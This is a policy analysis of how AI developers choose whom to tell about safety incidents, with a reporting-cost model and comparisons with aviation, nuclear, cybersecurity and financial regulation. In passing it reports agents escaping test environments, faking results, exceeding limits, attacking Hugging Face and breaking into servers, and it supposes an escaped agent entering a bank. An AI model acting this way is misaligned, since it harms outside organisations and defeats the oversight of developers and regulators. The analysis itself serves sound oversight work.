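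Developers mostly told the affected organisation or its government, and then the public. The European Commission also heard privately about two of the six cases. None of the six is known to have become public through a legally required report. GovAI found the same pattern more generally, with the public learning of recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by developers, breached companies and government evaluators. The published accounts of the six cases do not mention a warning through the Frontier Model Forum, though its members could have exchanged one confidentially.

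Slow detection seems to have caused more of the delay than slow notification, at least in the two cases with a known date of discovery. OpenAI took eight days to notice the activity that led it to the Hugging Face attack and one more day to tell Hugging Face. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false police tip and much less time to tell the police. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule. Developers could make the other cases easier to judge by publishing the date they discovered each incident.

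The table includes only disclosed incidents. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted containment failures, KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not prove they had none. Google's model had reached the three companies two months earlier.

METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Fladgate also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents went beyond acceptable limits. Many of these may be trivial, and most may never have affected anyone outside the companies. Even so, the six cases are a small and unrepresentative selection.

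OpenAI and Anthropic account for five of the six cases. This could mean that their models cause more incidents, or that the two companies search harder and disclose more than their rivals. The table also probably understates delays across the industry, because it omits organisations that have never received a warning.

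## Whether powers and control explain the choice of body

Developers reported most of the 2026 incidents without a clear legal duty, so they had some choice about whom to tell. One explanation is that, when they can choose, developers share the most information with bodies that cannot punish them and whose terms they can shape.

This explanation would be wrong if developers regularly volunteered more to a regulator than to a body without powers that wanted the same information. The part about control would be wrong if a government institute without powers received as much as a forum run by the developers, since the main difference between the two is who controls them. The explanation does not cover information that the law requires developers to hand over.

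### The costs of reporting and of silence

Suppose a developer has discovered an incident and is deciding whether to tell an authority. It can compare two expected costs:

Cost of reporting = r × S + l × C − b

Cost of silence = d × (S + H)

In the first line, r is the chance that the report leads to a sanction, and S is the size of the sanction. l is the chance of a leak, and C is the harm a leak would do through lost customers, lawsuits or exposed secrets. The developer subtracts b, the value of any help it gets in return. In the second line, d is the chance that someone discovers the incident anyway, and H is the additional harm from having concealed it, such as a heavier penalty or a loss of trust.

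As an invented example, let r be 0.2, S 50, l 0.1, C 20, b 1 and H 30, with dollar amounts in millions. Reporting then costs 10 + 2 − 1 = 11, and silence costs 80 × d, so silence is cheaper when d is below 11/80, or about 0.14. A developer that cared only about these costs would stay silent if it put the chance of discovery at one in ten and report if it put it at one in five.

| Change to the invented example | Cost of reporting | Silence is cheaper until d exceeds |
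|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0.14 |
| Nobody punishes a developer for what it reports (r = 0) | 1 | 0.01 |
| Reports never leak (l = 0) | 9 | 0.11 |
| The sanction is four times as large (S = 200) | 41 | 0.18 |
| Concealment does three times as much harm to the developer (H = 90) | 11 | 0.08 |

A body's powers affect r and S. A developer's control over the body mainly affects l, because deciding who reads a report and what the body publishes reduces the risk of a damaging leak. Removing the sanction makes a bigger difference here than removing the leak, but only because of the numbers chosen.

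The larger sanction makes silence slightly more attractive, because it increases the penalty for reporting an incident as well as the penalty for being caught hiding one. But the power to inspect a developer's logs raises d, the chance that the regulator finds an unreported incident, and if d rises enough, the developer is better off reporting. Powers are therefore likely to discourage voluntary reports mainly where the authority is unlikely to find the incident by itself.

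The calculation is different for an industry forum. Telling rivals does not protect a developer from a regulator that finds out later, so the developer only has to weigh the forum's help against the risk of a leak. With the invented numbers, it would share only if the chance of a leak fell below 0.05, which is why the Frontier Model Forum's confidentiality rules matter so much to its members.

The formula assumes that an authority punishes every concealed incident it discovers. If it punished only half of them, a developer would lose less by staying silent whenever d was below 0.20. The formula also leaves out a developer's wish to protect other people, which may lead it to report an incident even when it expects to lose by doing so.

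### Incidents with an outside victim

If the explanation is right, developers should report incidents with an outside victim more readily than internal ones. A victim has its own logs and a reason to investigate, so discovery is more likely. Suppose, in the invented example, that the chance of discovery, d, is 0.05 for an internal incident and 0.5 for one with a victim. The expected loss from silence is then 4 for the internal incident and 40 for the other, while the loss from reporting is 11 for both.

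The six cases in the table of incidents cannot test this prediction, because all of them affected an outside organisation. Mitiga counted roughly 30 disclosed incidents, about half of which reached an outside party, so developers also disclosed about 15 that did not. Those 15 may be evidence against the prediction, but the count does not show how many incidents of each kind went undisclosed. If most of the tens of thousands of cases that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating stayed inside the companies, developers have disclosed only a tiny share of their internal incidents. That would not prove concealment, because many of the cases may be trivial.

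OpenAI's publication of six internal incidents in September is also a mild counterexample. Nobody outside the company was likely to discover them, but disclosing a few incidents it had chosen itself probably did it little harm.

A law could make internal incidents harder to hide. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, Carson (2026), who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for mandatory reporting of incidents during internal training and testing. Carson also wants developers to preserve the logs and records of what agents did. These measures would raise d in the formula for incidents without an outside victim, where d is lowest.

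### Sharing under the White House commitments

Sixteen companies eventually made the voluntary commitments to the White House that began in 2023, one of which was to share information. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked for public evidence that the companies had kept these commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used only information that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

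| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |

The gap between nine companies and two is what we would expect under this explanation. The two that shared with government, OpenAI and Anthropic, earned the point through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by the same institute, but membership evidently did not commit them to sharing much, since Wang and colleagues found no evidence that they gave the government non-public information through it.

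The institute had no power to punish anyone, however, so fear of sanctions from it cannot explain the gap. Control might explain it, but so might the institute's age and the choice of companies. The institute was barely a year old at the end of 2024, and the 16 companies included Adobe and Salesforce, whose main business is not training frontier models. By May 2026, Google and Microsoft also had testing agreements, which raised the number of companies with agreements from two to four, so some of the gap was probably due to delay.

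The scores also leave out anything companies shared privately, such as a confidential warning to an agency. Companies had not promised to publish evidence of most of their actions, so the study is better evidence of how little outsiders could verify than of how much companies shared.

### Promises to inform governments

Developers' safety frameworks describe how they will manage severe risks, and show what they are willing to promise in writing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study came from SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management.

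One criterion was whether the company shares information with industry peers and government bodies. Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90%. Amazon scored 75%, and Google DeepMind and Nvidia each scored 50%. Meta, xAI and Cohere each scored 25%, while OpenAI, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver each scored 10%. Magic, an American start-up, scored zero. Each score covers both peers and governments, so it cannot show which a developer prefers, although the wording of the promises gives some clues.

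Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than the second safety level in the company's framework. It also promised to tell both government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, about worrying capabilities related to weapons. In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in the August version it said only that it "may notify" them.

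The clearest evidence about control is that none of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. This does not mean that companies suppress reports, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood publish unflattering findings. But every company kept the option of interfering, including those that scored highest for sharing.

The Future of Life Institute examined promises to governments separately in late 2025. Among five leading American developers, it found commitments to notify a government at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but none at OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Google DeepMind said only that it would "aim to" share information about serious unmitigated risks.

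OpenAI's behaviour shows how poorly such promises predict what a developer will do. It scored 10% in SaferAI's study, and the Future of Life Institute found no commitment from it. Yet it was one of the first two developers to sign a testing agreement with the US government, and it told the European Commission about the Hugging Face attack before telling the public. One possible reason for the difference is that California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so making a specific promise carries a risk of punishment that giving notice without a promise does not. This cannot explain why xAI weakened its wording, because it did so before California's law passed.

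Developers have been much more open about misuse by outsiders. The Future of Life Institute listed eight OpenAI reports on malicious uses of its models between February 2024 and October 2025, and two from Anthropic in 2025. Such reports carry relatively little risk of a sanction, because the main wrongdoer is a criminal or a foreign state, and they can make the developer look vigilant. A developer has neither advantage when it reports that its own agent broke into a server.

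### Who signed the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice should be a harder test, because the AI Office has more power over developers than any of the voluntary bodies does. The Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign. Later that month xAI said it would sign only the chapter on safety and security, calling the Code's copyright rules an overreach.

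A developer that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act. According to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, signatories should be presumed to comply with the duties the Code covers. Others can prove compliance in different ways, but the Commission has said they will face stricter checks. By refusing, Meta kept more control over how it complies, but it is still subject to the Commission's powers and may have made an inspection more likely. Its refusal therefore fits the part of the explanation about control but not the part about powers.

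Signing also gives a developer some influence, because signatories meet the AI Office in a task force to discuss how to apply the Code, as *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* describes. They do not always get what they want. At the July 2026 meeting, the Office told them they could rely on "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof. These clauses let a developer judge its model's risk against what other models already make possible.

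xAI's partial signature is harder to reconcile with this explanation. The company accepted the chapter that sets deadlines for reporting incidents but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. If it had mainly been worried about giving dangerous information to a powerful regulator, it would have done the reverse.

The table compares the Code with three arrangements that have no legal power to punish developers. The last column gives the scores from Stelling and colleagues.

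| Developer | Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement | CAISI testing agreement by May 2026 | White House Accord | EU Code | Promised sharing with peers and governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Signed | Signed | 90% |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Signed | Signed | 50% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Signed | Signed | 10% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Not signed | Signed | 10% |
| xAI | No | Yes | Signed by its owner, SpaceX | Safety chapter only | 25% |
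| Meta | Yes | No | Signed | Refused | 25% |

Five of the six developers joined each of the three arrangements without powers, and five accepted the safety chapter of the Code. Membership therefore shows no general preference for bodies that cannot punish. Meta comes closest to showing one, since it refused the Code but signed the Accord, which Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted with the EU's approach. However, Meta also stayed out of the testing agreements with CAISI, which cannot punish it either.

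Membership is only a rough measure, because a developer can join a body and tell it very little. The Commission's powers may also be the reason some developers signed. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that two days before the Commission could begin to impose fines, OpenAI set out how its work followed the Code. The prospect of fines seems to have led OpenAI to disclose more.

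Developers that told the Commission about incidents still faced further scrutiny. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in late November 2026. Both companies had told it about their summer incidents before the public knew. The Commission might have questioned them even if they had not reported, but a rival deciding whether to volunteer information could easily conclude that reporting leads to an investigation.

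### Other reasons for choosing a body

Expertise and security clearances explain the choice of testers better than control does. Developers send CAISI models with reduced safeguards, although it is a government institute and other agencies may see the results. A developer that cared most about control would share such models only with its own staff and chosen contractors. But only governments can test a model against classified knowledge of weapons programmes. CAISI cannot punish developers, so these agreements fit the view that developers avoid bodies with powers over them, but they count against the view that developers care most about control.

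**A legal duty** can override a developer's preferences. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to report unlawful content and misuse by users to the authorities. The rules are more about controlling information than about catastrophic risk, but Z.ai, a Chinese developer they cover, told the institute that it had a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about particular risks. If developers in a country report mainly because they must, their reports are weak evidence of which body they would choose.

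**National loyalty** would lead developers to favour their own government. Anthropic's framework names an American authority, and G42 promises the UAE government "more detailed information" than it offers industry partners. A home government usually has the most power over a company, so a developer that feared this power should share less with it. G42's promise therefore supports the loyalty explanation, unless the company is so close to its government that it has little to fear. But loyalty does not explain why two American developers told the European Commission about their incidents before telling the public.

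Reputation is hard to separate from a developer's comparison of the risks of sharing and concealing, because a leak and the discovery that it concealed something can both damage its reputation. Concern for reputation would explain the many reports on misuse by outsiders. It would also explain a prompt confession once a victim had started to investigate, but so would fear of discovery.

**Fear of lawsuits** should make a developer cautious with every recipient, because a plaintiff may be able to demand a damaging document no matter who received it. It is therefore a better explanation for guarded reports than for a developer's choice of body. It did not stop OpenAI from letting outside researchers read its agents' transcripts in the Hugging Face case, but by then the public already knew about the attack, and refusing to cooperate might have looked worse.

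**Pressure from staff** can make it riskier for a company to stay silent, since an employee who objects may tell the public. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Days later Amodei called for slower development, though he may already have planned to. Stelling and colleagues also scored how well each framework encouraged staff to speak up, and found no clear link between these scores and those for promising to share. Anthropic and G42 did well on both. Microsoft scored 75% for encouraging staff to speak up and 10% for sharing, while Amazon scored zero for speaking up and 75% for sharing. Both scores measure written policy, so staff pressure may still influence what companies disclose.

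### Developers that asked for binding rules

Some developers have asked Congress to create a body with powers, which is odd if developers avoid such bodies. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump was suspicious of the idea and asked on 14 September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. An obvious reply is that the rules these leaders support would not bankrupt them.

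Anthropic's backing for California's SB 53 in September 2025 is good evidence against the explanation, because the bill became law and binds Anthropic. The company would have preferred federal rules but said that powerful AI would not wait for "consensus in Washington", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. However, the law is not very burdensome for Anthropic, because its maximum fine is small for a large developer and its definition of an incident leaves out most of what Anthropic has since disclosed.

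OpenAI has endorsed proposals with stronger powers. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that it favoured both the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives and a proposal being developed in the Senate. "Whatever we can get through," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Anthropic has shown lawmakers its own draft.

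| Proposal | Developer that supports it | Who could stop a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | OpenAI | The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois |
| Senate proposal, September 2026 | OpenAI | The government, though companies could challenge it in federal court; details unsettled | Would stop states from enforcing some of their AI laws |
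| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Anthropic | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Would override some rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to independent review. Developers that disobeyed an order could face civil or criminal penalties. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products. OpenAI would find such auditors much harder to control than auditors it had hired itself.

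Developers risk little by endorsing a bill that is unlikely to become law. The Senate proposal was unlikely to pass, and Trump had suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. Developers may also want a single federal law because it would replace several state ones. A company that would rather not disclose its own failures can still benefit from a general duty to report, because its rivals would have to disclose theirs too. Developers can therefore support such a law and still be reluctant to report voluntarily.

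#### Rules that developers helped to write

Anthropic set the terms of its draft bill itself, and they are what one would expect from a company that wants to limit the government's powers over it. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic (over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt). The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, every other federal agency would lose any power to suspend a model. The draft would make it much harder to repeat June's export controls, which forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

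Other parts of the draft would reduce Anthropic's control. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. They could pay their own evaluators, but an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours, whether or not the developer agreed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, said the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act but more than other frontier laboratories had offered.

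The draft does not fit the charge that leading companies want regulation to shut out small competitors. It builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June. That framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic would bear costs that a start-up would avoid. The concern that developers prefer rules they helped to write is more convincing when applied to limits on officials than to barriers to rivals.

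Lobbying records add little to the evidence about motives. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* reports that Anthropic spent $2.1 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.5 million, both company records. OpenAI's topics included oversight of AI safety and antitrust protection for sharing information, so it was working on both rules for a public authority and easier exchange between companies. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks behind the planned Standards Authority had begun before Amodei's public call for coordination.

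A better test may come in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reports and override only weaker state laws. OpenAI endorsed the earlier version, which offered developers more relief from state rules. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, so the bill has a better chance of passing there, though Trump could still veto it. If OpenAI also supports the stricter version, that will be stronger evidence than any statement so far that it is willing to accept a regulator it cannot control.

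## What aviation, nuclear power, cybersecurity and finance show

Pilots, nuclear operators, banks and brokers also have reasons to keep quiet about their mistakes, but each of their industries has found ways to learn about many of them. In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum cites aviation and nuclear energy as industries that have dealt with similar problems. Developers could conclude from these examples that people share information when they are promised confidentiality. Supporters of regulation can reply that confidential sharing works elsewhere only because a regulator with real powers backs it. If they are right, a forum of AI developers without such a regulator will learn less than its founders hope.

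### Aviation

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines flight had a similar incident that October, but the airline shared the lesson only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, set up a voluntary reporting programme the following spring, but it had little success. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its "regulatory and enforcement roles" would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, and the FAA helps to pay for it.

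Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all file reports. NASA's briefing and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe what happens next:

1. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA with the names still attached. Reports of accidents go to the FAA and the accident investigators in the same way.
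2. If a report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without names, to an organisation able to fix it.
3. Analysts choose some reports for closer study and may telephone the reporter for details.
4. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as a dated receipt, and destroys the original.
5. The edited reports that analysts studied closely go into a public database.

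The FAA promises not to seek these reports or use them to punish anyone, except where they concern a crime or an accident. It may still hear of the same mistake from someone else. The pilot can then produce NASA's receipt, and although the FAA may record a violation, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the mistake was not deliberate
- it involved no crime, accident or sign that the pilot was unqualified
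- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the pilot filed the report within 10 days of the mistake, or of the date when he or she should have noticed it.

This waiver is valuable only because the FAA could otherwise suspend the licence. The FAA's power therefore helps NASA collect reports that the FAA could not collect itself.

People clearly trust the system. It received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, or 106,087 over the year. General Aviation News (2025) still reported more than 100,000 a year. The effect of the reports is harder to measure. By the end of 2023 NASA had received about 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that warns pilots off a piece of pavement, and after another, the FAA promised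 to correct a chart. Nobody can say how many crashes the reports have prevented, because NASA cannot order such repairs and because aircraft, training and warning systems have all improved since 1976.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigates crashes. It determines the probable cause and publishes its findings, but it can recommend changes, not require them. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require more air tour operators to carry equipment that warns of nearby aircraft. In November 2024 the FAA declined to add such requirements.

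#### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's analysis, which its chairwoman presented to Congress in Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, describes years of warnings:

- Through a single reporting programme, pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and planes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024.
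- Radar recorded 348 occasions between January 2018 and February 2025 when a helicopter on either of two routes came within 500 feet of a plane.
- An automated FAA system flagged 874 events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff classified none of them as a near midair collision.

Controllers at the airport first proposed moving or closing part of the helicopter route after a near miss in 2013. They recalled that their superiors gave little explanation for not adopting the idea. They also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on pilots' charts, but it refused because it used the term "hotspots" for hazards on the ground. After the collision, the FAA removed that part of the route within about six weeks.

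The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* lists the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. It also criticises the Army's safety management. The FAA both regulates aviation and runs the control towers, so its staff would have had to find fault with their own agency's routes.

Helicopter operators were also largely unaware that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. Homendy recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in such events, define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. AI has the same gaps in notification and definitions. Many organisations depend on the developer to tell them about an incident, and each developer decides for itself which uninstructed actions are "significant".

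### Nuclear power

In 1977 a valve stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. The lesson did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the same kind of valve stuck open in 1979 and part of the reactor core melted. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year.

INPO describes its own work in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. INPO has 22 members, including every company with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Members pay most of its yearly budget of about $110 million, and their chief executives sit on its board. Members report equipment failures and other events to INPO, which passes the details to the rest of the industry.

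About every two years, INPO staff and engineers from other companies inspect each plant. They judge it against standards that often go beyond the law, then give the company a written report and an overall score. Members must keep the report inside the company and may not use what they learn to gain a competitive advantage. If a member ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

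An unfavourable report can also raise a member's insurance rates, because INPO gives its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the operators' collective insurer. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it tells the company so that the company can report the violation. If the company doesn't, INPO makes sure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds out. The NRC licenses and inspects plants, and can fine an operator or shut a plant down.

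These arrangements weaken the Frontier Model Forum's argument that companies will withhold information if sharing it can trigger a duty to report. Nuclear operators share information under that condition. But they give up less by sharing than an AI developer would, because they already have to report violations to the NRC and a visiting team can see many of a plant's problems for itself.

INPO credits the industry's approach with large improvements. The typical American plant is now available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output, and radiation doses and workplace accidents are near record lows. But INPO is judging its own work. Stricter regulation and the high cost of shutdowns also gave operators reasons to improve. INPO admits the industry is struggling to meet its goal of halving serious events from the 2021 level.

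The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is better evidence of what the regulator adds. INPO had criticised the plant for years. In March 1987, the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the owner's management, and the company's top executives left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the plant could not operate.

#### Secrecy and the regulator

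A confidential body can also make a regulator less active. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), from a group that investigates government failures, quotes an NRC official's complaint that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". Opponents of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire obtained some of INPO's reports and said they revealed many problems that the NRC had not addressed when licensing the plant. These accounts come from critics of the industry, but they describe a real danger that officials will rely on a private inspector whose findings they do not fully see.

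In 1990 two members of the House, including Edward Markey, asked GAO, the federal government's auditor, to review the relationship between INPO and the NRC. Their letter described INPO's evaluations as a potentially useful source of information for the NRC, according to GAO (1991).

Under an agreement with INPO, the NRC now uses operating data that INPO collects, and NRC staff can observe some INPO inspections if the company concerned consents. Plant-specific results stay private.

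#### The international association

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, extends peer review to other countries. INPO runs one of WANO's four regional centres, in Atlanta. That centre's members include every American operator and two Chinese companies, so nuclear companies in the two countries have a channel for safety information that their AI developers lack. But INPO reports in its chapter of the NRC report that increasingly complex American export controls have reduced what it can share, and AI developers could expect the same difficulty.

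WANO is backed only by national regulators, which vary in strength. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a member when it melted down in 2011. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry later blamed collusion between the company, the government and the regulators. WANO's peer review had not made up for a regulator that was too close to the industry.

### Cybersecurity

Companies that compete for customers may face the same attackers, so a warning from one can protect the others. Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), the model for the proposed AI-ISAC, share these warnings within an industry. A 1998 presidential directive encouraged industries to create them. Most depend on their members for money and information, and members can usually leave.

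Suppose the escaped agent had entered a bank's server. The bank could send its ISAC the internet addresses the agent used and a description of the flaw it exploited. The centre's staff could remove the bank's name and mark the warning with a colour that shows how widely recipients may share it. Another bank could then block the same addresses within hours. The warning would not need to include how much the bank had lost or why the agent had acted as it did.

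An ISAC has no legal power to make a company report or to punish it for not reporting. Regulators' power over the members varies by industry. American banks must notify their federal regulator of serious computer incidents within 36 hours. The electricity industry's ISAC belongs to the organisation that enforces the industry's reliability standards, but the ISAC's work is kept separate from enforcement. Technology companies also have an ISAC, but no comparable regulator.

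#### The two federal laws

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious address or a way of defeating a security control. Companies that follow its rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information, can't be successfully sued for sharing. The act also protects the sharing from antitrust claims and bars officials from using the shared data to punish a company's lawful activities.

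The act clearly covers a stolen password or a malicious address. A jailbreak that makes a model explain how to grow a virus is a harder case, because it defeats a safeguard without necessarily threatening the security of a computer system. So the developers' lawyers could not safely assume that the act covers everything the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange.

The act's ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November, but only until 30 January 2026. Short renewals make the act less useful because a company planning a permanent sharing programme cannot know whether it will stay protected.

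CISA's pending rule on incident reports comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The rule will give companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA proposed the rule in 2024 and expected it to cover more than 300,000 organisations. Congress wanted a final version by October 2025, but the rule is still not in force.

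CIRCIA treats a company that reports better than one that doesn't. Officials may not base a penalty solely on information in a required report, and a plaintiff cannot use the report as evidence. If a company fails to report, CISA can ask it for information and then issue a subpoena, and may pass what it obtains through the subpoena to a regulator or prosecutor. Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the October practices for AI incidents can both protect companies that report and put those that don't at risk.

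There is little firm evidence of how well all this works. Members' continued participation suggests they find ISACs useful, but the centres rarely publish enough to show how many attacks they have prevented. Legal protection alone has not guaranteed sharing. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that activity on the government's automated system for exchanging threat data fell sharply between 2020 and 2022, although the 2015 act was fully in force.

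### Finance

FINRA, the private body on which Hassabis modelled his plan for AI standards, can bar brokers from the industry. Almost every firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to it, and fees from its more than 3,000 members provide most of its income. People from outside the industry must outnumber industry representatives on its board, which limits the members' control.

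Firms must report certain events to FINRA, usually within 30 days, such as a finding that they broke securities law. They also send it regular data on customer complaints. FINRA can inspect a firm, demand documents and require its staff to testify. It can then impose fines, suspend people, ban them from the industry or expel the firm. Much of the disciplinary record is public, so customers can look up a broker before investing.

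The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules, can inspect the organisation and can overturn its penalties. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The case suggests that if a law required developers to join SAFA, the planned AI standards body, SAFA would probably need a public supervisor before it could exclude a developer from the market.

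FINRA disciplines many brokers, but it has also missed very large frauds. Bernard Madoff's firm was a member when his Ponzi scheme collapsed in 2008. FINRA and its predecessor had examined the firm, and the SEC had received detailed complaints about Madoff, but the fraud took place in an advisory business outside FINRA's authority. A body for AI could have a similar gap in its authority if it supervised only released models while the most dangerous activity happened in internal tests.

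### The sectors compared with AI

The last row of the table uses the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, because it is the main arrangement for confidential sharing among AI developers.

| Body | Powers | Controllability | Number of firms | What a report contains | Authority behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: ASRS, run by NASA | None; it can only alert others | Low: a government agency runs it, with advice from the industry | Thousands; individuals file the reports | One person's account of a mistake or hazard, without names | FAA, which can fine people and suspend licences |
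| Nuclear power: INPO | None in law; it can inspect by agreement, affect insurance rates and suspend members | High, though in practice no operator has left | 22 members | Events, equipment failures and detailed inspection results | NRC, which can shut a plant down; the operators' insurer |
| Cybersecurity: ISACs | None | High in most industries | From dozens to thousands, depending on the industry | Signs of an attack, methods and fixes | Varies from strict regulators to almost none |
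| Finance: FINRA | High: it can demand information, inspect, fine and expel | Fairly low: members fund it but cannot leave and stay in business | More than 3,000 | Violations, complaints and disciplinary events | SEC |
| Frontier AI: Frontier Model Forum | None in law | High | 6 | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | No licensing regulator; the EU's AI Office and some states have powers over developers but no formal link to the agreement |

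### Whether sharing needs a regulator

A regulator might help by giving people a reason to report a problem and by making someone fix it. The evidence differs for each.

A regulator seems to help incident reporting most when another body collects the reports. NASA's system succeeded where the FAA's own programme had not, partly because of the penalty waiver. The comparison is imperfect because the FAA's programme lasted only about a year, but it supports the view that people tell more to a body that cannot punish them. It also suggests that another body's power to punish can make people more willing to report.

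The technology companies' ISAC is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Its members share warnings without a licensing regulator because each can use them to protect itself from the same attackers. AI developers have a similar motive to exchange jailbreaks and news of intruders, but much less reason to describe how their own agent broke into someone else's server. The Frontier Model Forum may therefore work fairly well for sharing flaws and threats without a regulator, but receive few reports of control incidents.

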